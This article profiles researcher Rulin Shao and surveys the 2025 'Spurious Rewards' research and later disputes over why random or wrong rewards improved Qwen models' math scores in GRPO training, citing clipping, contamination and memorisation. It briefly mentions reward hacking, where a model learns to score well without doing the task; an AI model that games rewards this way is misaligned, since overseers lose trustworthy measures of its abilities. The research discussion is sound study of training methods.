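# Rulin Shao, spurious rewards and what drives reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

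## Rulin Shao's early work and the training method as it stood in early 2025

Rulin Shao is a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington who works on language models, their training data and the rewards used to train them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random or deliberately wrong rewards could raise some language models' mathematics scores almost as much as correct rewards did. Shao shares equal first authorship of the paper with Shuyue Stella Li, Rui Xin and Scott Geng.

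### Career

Shao studied mathematics at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, then took a master's in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Eric Xing. The Org's staff-directory profile, *Rulin Shao*, also lists a research assistantship at Harvard on federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Shao joined Amazon Web Services as an applied scientist in January 2023 to work on language model pretraining, according to Shao's homepage. That September, Shao began a PhD at the University of Washington under Pang Wei Koh and Luke Zettlemoyer. Shao went to Meta as an intern in June 2024 and stayed on from September as a visiting researcher, working with Scott Yih and Mike Lewis.

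Shao's projects in these years included LightSeq, a method for training models on very long inputs, and a large store of text for models to search. Koh and Zettlemoyer are the last two names on the June 2025 paper, which lists Shao's affiliation as the University of Washington.

### Vision transformers under attack

In an early first-author study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) asked whether vision transformers, then a new kind of image classifier, were harder to fool than the old kind.

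An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker searches for the altered image that maximises the classifier's loss (a numerical measure of its error) without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly after the attack. The team measured it on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their hardest test was AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

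The older classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns such as edges. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. The team compared twenty publicly available models: transformers, convolutional networks, hybrids of the two, and a few newer designs.

For example, ViT-S/16, a transformer, and ResNet50-32x4d, a convolutional network, each labelled 77.6% of unaltered images correctly. Under AutoAttack with a radius of 0.001, the transformer got 48.1% right and the convolutional network 13.2%. The best score, 59.8%, came from a transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose near neighbours also perform well.

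ViT-S/16 was trained on 14 million more images than the other model in the pair, but that probably does not explain the gap, because a convolutional network trained with 940 million extra images scored only 8.1%. The advantage was narrow, as ViT-S/16 fell to 6.0% at a radius of 0.003 and every model was at or near zero at 0.01. Some transformers did not share it. Swin-S/4, which restricts attention to small windows of the image, scored only 7.9% at the smallest radius.

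Shao and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks rely on high-frequency patterns, fine detail such as edges and lines, that correlate with the label but are easily disturbed by a tiny perturbation. To test this, they filtered the attacks. When they kept only the high-frequency part of the perturbation and raised the radius from 0.001 to 0.01, ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 3.3%, while that of the transformer ViT-B/16 dropped from 66.3% to 33.4%. With only the low-frequency part, both models lost about 16 points. As one would expect from this explanation, putting convolutional blocks in front of ViT-B/16 raised its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%.

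Other groups disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found that they are. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reported that individual transformers were just as vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the model. Differences in attack strength may explain some of the disagreement, since the gap in Shao's own results closes quickly as attacks get stronger.

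### DataComp-LM

By 2024 Shao was working on language models, including in a large collaboration on their training data. Comparisons between datasets were hard to trust because when one group's filtered dataset produced a better model than another's, the group might have had a better filter or used more compute.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *DataComp-LM* by holding everything except the data constant. They released a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also released 53 tests and fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. In the main track, participants pick a model size, select documents from the pool, run the training code unchanged and compare scores.

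In the team's 416 baseline experiments, filtering with a trained classifier appeared to be the step that mattered most. The best filter used fastText, a simple, lightweight text classifier. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half instruction-style answers and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They kept the tenth of the documents that it scored highest.

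Their main measure is the average score on 22 language tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 100. With the fastText filter, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 for rule-based cleaning alone and 28.6 for asking a language model whether each document was useful. When Wikipedia replaced the instruction-style text as the source of good examples, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 instead of 41.0.

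At full scale, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That was 6.6 percentage points above the previous best model with public training data, with 40% less compute. The team also checked for contamination, which means that test problems or their solutions appear in the training data. They removed the MMLU questions they could find and repeated a smaller training run. Its score went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

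DataComp-LM has 59 authors. In its contribution section, the paper lists Shao only under the evaluation framework, along with eight others, including Rui Xin, later a co-first author of *Spurious Rewards*.

### How RLVR and GRPO work

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. Pretraining on a large body of text sets these probabilities and produces a base model.

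Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then adjusts the probabilities using the model's own answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning base models into assistants, gave the method this name and used it as a final training stage. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, and a program checks the attempt. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Under the ground-truth reward, a rollout earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

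Most RLVR work in early 2025 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the model's weights. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first author is Zhihong Shao, a different person from Rulin Shao, and "Shao et al., 2024" in this literature usually refers to Zhihong.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples several rollouts for the same problem and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

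advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

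Every token in the first rollout has an advantage of 1.73, so the update makes those tokens more likely in that context. Tokens in the other three rollouts have −0.58, so the update makes them less likely. This is crude, because the update reinforces a muddled but harmless step in the successful rollout as much as the rest.

The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage, positive or negative. With three right answers and one wrong one, each right answer would have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the rewarded answer was correct, so the table would be the same if the 1 had gone to a wrong answer.

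Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so a trainer may take several update steps from one batch. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. GRPO tracks this change with a probability ratio, which matters for the later argument over spurious rewards. The ratio is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.22 has a ratio of 1.1. The training objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, so it improves when tokens from good rollouts become more likely and tokens from bad ones become less likely.

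Without a limit, that would reward ever larger changes based on a few samples. Clipping, which GRPO inherits from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), sets a band around a ratio of 1, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, for the token that started at 0.20, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.24 if the advantage is positive, or decreases below 0.16 if it is negative.

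Clipping reduces the incentive to move the ratio outside the band but doesn't prevent it from moving there, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Updates made for other tokens can still push a token's ratio outside the band. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. GRPO also usually includes a separate penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

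*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with 64 rollouts per question to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a trained neural network. A year later, most people practising RLVR used the automatic check instead.

### What researchers believed in spring 2025

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, made GRPO popular. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in large-scale reasoning training to prevent reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task. Zhihong Shao's team had already warned in *DeepSeekMath* that training algorithms relied completely on the reward signal, although about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated mathematics dataset were wrong.

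This rested on a common view of RLVR, in which the model explores, the reward reinforces what works, and the model acquires reasoning abilities that the base model lacked. On that view, a poor reward should teach the model poor mathematics.

Two papers from April 2025 fit it poorly. Both relied mainly on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that recent attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results had used the same family.

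In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one. A different problem, which also worked well as the only training example, asks for a wind speed. Its answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 for the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so at first most of its attempts gave the more accurate answer and earned no reward for it.

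Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions without an answer key. For each problem they sampled 64 answers, took the most common one as the label, and rewarded agreement with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Models from other families improved less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% and Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0%.

A majority vote can only reinforce what the model already tends to output, and a single easy problem contains little mathematics. Results like these fit a rival view that RLVR mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued for this view directly. It found that base models could already produce the reasoning paths of RLVR models, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went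 on.

*DeepSeekMath* had shown signs of the same thing. There, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among many samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The model had become more consistent but apparently could not solve more problems.

In the one-example study, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no reward for correct answers, only to spread its probabilities over more varied tokens. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 27.4 points. They also traced a large part of the gain from ordinary RLVR on the full set of problems to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

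## The 2025 experiments: what random and wrong rewards did

One-example training and majority voting still used rewards with some connection to the right answer. Shao and colleagues wanted to know how little information a reward could give the model before RLVR stopped working, so they ran the same training with progressively worse rewards.

### Design

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems with known answers. For each batch, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and the trainer made eight updates from those 1,024 rollouts. The team left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, since it would have made the effect of the reward harder to isolate. The main runs lasted 300 steps. They compared five rewards, each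 either 1 or 0:

- **Ground truth:** 1 for a correct final answer.
- **Majority vote:** 1 for matching the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts at the problem. The team computed these labels once, whereas TTRL updates them during training.
- **Format:** 1 for putting anything at all inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that Qwen's default prompt requests for the final answer.
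- **Incorrect label:** 1 for matching a wrong answer. The team kept only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer.
- **Random:** 1 with a probability of 0.5, whatever the response contained.

Everything else stayed the same, except that the incorrect-label run used only a subset of the problems, presumably harder ones on average.

### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

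Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards took longer to work than the others. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they helped only after about 100 steps.

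The probability of a reward affected the speed of learning much more than the final gain. Shao and colleagues also tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and those runs eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts contains a rewarded rollout, so the model learns from one problem per batch on average. At 0, every rollout earns the same reward, and the model did not change.

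Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain why random rewards help. They point out that the improvement can't come from reinforcing mostly correct answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects cancel on average.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder and has 30 questions in each year's set. On the 2024 questions, the model gained 15.3 points from ground-truth rewards, 10.3 from format rewards, and 10.2 each from incorrect and random rewards. The 2025 questions postdate the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. On those questions, ground-truth rewards clearly produced the largest gain, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

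Small differences in AIME scores are unreliable because the scores vary with the random seed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models repeatedly on small competition tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, and Shao's team averaged eight. The ranking of the weaker rewards on AIME 2025 is therefore uncertain, but the fall from about ten points on AIME 2024 is harder to attribute to noise. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are further from what Qwen saw in pretraining. Contamination of the older tests would produce the same pattern.

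### Llama and OLMo

The team repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and every reward except the random one clearly improved their scores. The other six came from Meta's Llama 3 family and from OLMo 2, a family whose training data is public. Spurious rewards nearly always left these six models' scores flat or lowered them. OLMo2-7B, for example, started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from ground-truth rewards, but no other reward helped it much.

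Shao and colleagues then ran TTRL and one-example training on all ten models. Both methods improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the team did not tune either method for the new models and used the same single training problem for all. Their one-example run brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8%, while the model that the method's inventors released scores 71.2%. Zuo and colleagues' own TTRL run had also improved Llama 3.1 8B.

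### Code reasoning

To explain the difference, Shao and colleagues compared the answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo2-7B gave before reinforcement learning. Qwen often wrote Python as part of its solution even though it could not run the code, a behavior they call code reasoning.

One MATH-500 problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the distance formula, writes a short program to apply it, and then writes the output the program would print, 10.816653826391969. The model predicts these digits token by token, and they are correct. It then simplifies √117 to 3√13, the correct answer.

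Whether the model uses code depends on how the problem is worded. Asked what 999 is in base six, it wrote a conversion program but predicted the output as 4323 instead of 4343. Asked the same about 1,000, it wrote a similar program and got the right answer. But when the team rephrased the problem as expressing 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it in prose. Shao and colleagues infer that Qwen's pretraining data included many problems in the standard wording with code in their solutions.

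Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct. The first version of the paper gives two accuracy figures for responses without code, 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.

The share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under the majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards. It rose more slowly under random rewards but reached 95.6%. Under ground-truth rewards, it also rose at first, but then fell as the model's prose answers improved. After 150 steps, the model used code on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 at the start. This suggests that correct rewards taught the model something the spurious ones did not.

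The team also sorted the test problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which it had switched from prose to code. The share was higher in the random-reward run, where the model had 78 more correct answers at step 150 than at the start, 64 of them on problems where it had switched to code. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, its accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. Random rewards apparently made the model write code more often without making it better at solving problems that way.

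By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved by using code less often. Before training, 92.2% of its responses contained code, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without. 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. OLMo2-7B-SFT also wrote a lot of code that did not help, while OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote none.

### Forcing and forbidding code

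These counts don't prove that code caused the gains, since the model might use code on easier problems. So Shao and colleagues changed how often the models used code.

First, they made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points to 64.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's by 24.2 points to 60.4%. Most of the other models got worse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6 points to 15.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points to 22.2%.

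Next, they trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening sentence, while the other models improved little.

Finally, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and also avoided the word "python". With this ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the incorrect-label reward helped as much as before on MATH-500, and it still helped, though less, on AMC (another set of competition problems) and AIME. Ground-truth rewards also still worked. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was poor, the ban turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect-label reward.

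Code reasoning therefore can't fully explain the incorrect-label result. Shao and colleagues propose that training also brings out other useful habits, such as not repeating text. Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo models do, and giving a reward of 1 to any response in which no string appeared more than ten times also raised their scores. The team reports no run that combined random rewards with the ban on code, so the evidence that code reasoning explains the random-reward result comes only from the counts and the two experiments that encouraged code.

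Shao and colleagues have two guesses about why incorrect labels help. The first is that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. In slides on the paper, they add that a few of the labels are variants of the correct answer that the scoring program failed to recognise. The second guess is that the reward works partly as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if it contains an answer the program can find. That probably explains only part of the effect, because training with the format reward produced a gain ten points smaller than training with incorrect labels.

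### Were the starting scores too low?

All these gains are measured from a starting score of 49.4%, which other researchers soon questioned. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study. They compared each paper's scores for its untrained models with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score under a better evaluation.

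Chandak and colleagues suggested several causes, including poor prompts, programs that failed to find the answer in a response, unsuitable sampling temperatures and tight limits on response length. They argued that if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to cope with these problems, a better prompt could achieve the same without training.

A different evaluation set-up gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 64.3% on MATH-500. Measured from that score, the gain from ground-truth rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5, and the gain from format rewards disappears. But the trained models' scores still come from the original set-up, and a better one might have raised them too.

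Shao's team had data on this from testing the untrained model with five prompts. One, which they call a spurious prompt, was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from another RLVR project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
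| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, more than any of the prompts about mathematics did. This brought the model within two points of the score reached after 300 steps of training with random rewards. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), the Spurious Rewards team asked whether this was a feature or a bug. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help, so this text was a lucky choice, but the result shows that the default score is a poor measure of what the model can do.

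Shao and colleagues then trained the model with each prompt. The default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo runs ended at similar scores, though they started as much as 14 points apart. A better prompt therefore mostly raised the starting score and left less to gain from training, which supports Chandak and colleagues on the size of the effect. Some of the effect remains, since ground-truth training still reached scores that none of the five prompts produced without training.

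Answer format accounts for part of the low starting score. With the default prompt, about a fifth of responses had no answer the scoring program could read. If those responses had been readable and as accurate as the rest, the score would have been about 63%, almost exactly the model's score after training with the format reward. But format can't explain the effect of the Lorem ipsum prompt, which increased the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points.

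Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of answer format more directly, on models that other groups had trained with ordinary correct rewards. Lyu scored the same responses twice, first with answer-reading programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text. On one science question, the untrained model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model puts B in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the untrained model wrong, although both models chose B.

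For four pairs of trained and untrained models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared under the second program. For one pair with 32 billion parameters, only 2.1% disappeared, perhaps because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

Programs that read only the box showed almost no such effect on MATH-500. Both trained and untrained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the second program could read, so answers in the wrong place probably explain little of the gains in Shao's experiments. However, Lyu's method doesn't count learning to state an answer at all as a change of format, and some of Qwen's unreadable responses may have contained no answer.

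By February 2026, Shao's team was describing its own results more sceptically. In the revised paper's abstract, they write that even random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In a summary for ICML 2026, they recommend that researchers test new training methods on several model families and use spurious rewards as a control.

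## The dispute over the cause, June 2025 to October 2026

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, which should have left it roughly where it started. In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, and random rewards favor no rollout over another, so the expected advantage of every rollout is zero. A single update may shift the model by chance, but over many updates the shifts should cancel. Researchers have since attributed the gain to a side effect of clipping, leaked test problems and the state of the model before training.

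### Clipping bias

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in clipping, which can take effect from the second update on each batch. With a range of ε, clipping cancels the upward push from a positive advantage once a token's ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and the downward push from a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average. Call that strength μ, which is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage. There are then three cases:

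| Token's ratio | Pushes that survive clipping | Average effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Upward only | Rises, with strength μ |
| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Both | None |
| Above 1 + ε | Downward only | Falls, with strength μ |

On average, clipping pulls a token's probability back towards what it was when the model wrote the rollout. This favours some kinds of answer over others only because the width of the allowed range is proportional to that starting probability.

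The team used an ε of 0.2, so a token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping starts to push it down after a rise of only 0.004. Shao and colleagues infer that rare tokens have difficulty becoming more likely and that probability concentrates on what the model was already likely to produce. In Qwen2.5-Math models that includes code reasoning, which the Llama models lack.

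The three cases follow from the GRPO objective, but the last step of the argument relies on two examples. A rare token's probability can also drift below 0.016, and clipping then pushes it up. The team presents the argument as a conjecture in the first version of the paper.

Earlier researchers who trained with correct rewards had already found that the upper limit held back unlikely tokens and discouraged exploration. The co-author Nathan Lambert quotes them in his Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

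### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the conjecture by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the objective. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. They did this either by using all 1,024 rollouts in a single update or by generating only enough rollouts for one update at a time.

With clipping, the average token probability in the model's rollouts rose during training, and so did the share of code reasoning. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly level. Across several random seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average.

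Individual runs varied widely, however. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the objective, some runs still reached high accuracy. They suggest that groups of only 16 rollouts make the updates noisy, and that this noise sometimes reinforces a useful habit by accident. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates. Random rewards work slowly even with clipping, so the flat scores in those runs are weak evidence.

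In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they proposed clipping bias as the explanation.

Experiments with other algorithms gave the clipping explanation some support. In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two algorithms that do not clip, RLOO and REBEL, and two that do, PPO and GRPO. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left the model's score flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but GRPO raised it on one random seed and lowered it on another.

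They also tried GRPO on a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of two options. Both options gave the same average reward, yet GRPO came to favour the one that was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without clipping, did not. A bandit involves no reasoning and no leaked test, so this bias must come from the algorithm. But a bias towards likely answers raises a score only if those answers are good, and the seed on which GRPO made the model worse is hard to reconcile with the consistent gains that Shao's team reported. The settings also differed, since Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high and cut off rollouts at 1,024 tokens.

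### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. They copied most of Shao's settings, including the model, training problems and learning rate. They say their prompt differed because it asked for a boxed answer, but Shao's team describes the same request as part of Qwen's default prompt.

In their training runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2% at a time. From the average, they calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

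That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio. The figure of 17 compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards the unclipped part is positive as often as negative, so its size measures noise. Suppose someone takes 17 paces forward or back at random, then one pace forward, and repeats this 2,400 times, the number of updates in a 300-step training run. The random moves alone would typically leave them about 830 paces from the start, while the single paces would carry them 2,400 paces forward. Training is messier, and the clipping correction doesn't always point the same way, but a small steady drift can still outweigh much larger noise.

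The repeated runs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also tried narrower clipping ranges of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed at each setting, and the successful ones ended near 70% on MATH-500, as successful runs had at 0.2.

This contradicts the averages that Shao's team reported. Both groups had unclipped runs that succeeded, so random rewards can work without clipping. It is still unclear whether clipping makes success more likely, because outcomes vary too much between seeds to tell from a handful of runs.

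The groups agree that clipping concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Chen and colleagues tracked this using entropy, which is lower when the probability is more concentrated. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve either way. When they trained the model with clipping on harder problems from past AIME contests, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated with little lasting gain, so greater concentration does not by itself raise scores.

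### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that the outcome depends on how strong the model is on the given problems. They calculate how much reward the correct rollouts in a group lose when coin tosses replace accurate labels, measuring reward after GRPO subtracts the mean. If n of 16 rollouts are correct, the expected loss is n(16 − n) ÷ 16, which is 4 for 8 correct rollouts and 1.75 for 14. Random fluctuations around the expected loss shrink in the same way, which would explain why stronger models' scores move more smoothly during training.

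The calculation explains stability better than improvement. A very weak model with only 2 correct rollouts also loses just 1.75. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two cases by showing that as a model gets stronger, a smaller share of its loss comes from groups in which rewarded mistakes outnumber unrewarded correct answers. But the expected loss is exactly the amount that accurate labels would have provided, so a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. Random labels give correct answers no net reward on average, however strong the model is.

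As evidence, Chen and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, improved when they trained it with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. They conclude that contamination can't account for the gains. The small Qwen model didn't improve, which does suggest that contamination is not enough on its own. The Llama result is less useful, because they acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B, another model that improved in their experiments, comes from the Qwen team.

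*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also links such odd results to a model's existing ability. It measures that ability by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, a more generous test than accuracy on a single attempt.

### Leaked test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word.

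| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of one problem and solved it correctly when given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full problem asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened problems from MATH-500, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench.

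These completions are hard to explain unless the model had already seen the test. The pattern also matches Shao's results, in which spurious rewards produced smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

Contamination in the data did not prove that it caused the gains, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen improves under random rewards simply because it is good at mathematics. If so, it should improve on new problems too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic expressions that a program generated from random numbers and operations. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

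The two sets of problems differ in more than contamination. One of the arithmetic problems has the answer 8586.00036544592. Problems like this require long, exact calculation and offer less choice of method than competition problems. If random rewards mainly make a model use one method more often, they might help on MATH-500 but not on the arithmetic problems, even without contamination.

### Memory inside the model

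Qwen may have already seen the test, yet it scored only 49.4% before training. To explain this, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect labels, it got better at predicting the right answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo models got worse at both. The researchers take this as a sign that Qwen was recalling answers while its general command of language declined.

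To find where this happens, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons up or down.

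These experiments probably locate something that training changed, but it may not be memory. For the internal tests, the team counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching from prose to code would also have counted.

Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, but in Wu's experiment Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each one. Large gains on a test whose problems the model can't reproduce count against a purely memory-based explanation, although a model could have memorized an answer without the exact wording of the question.

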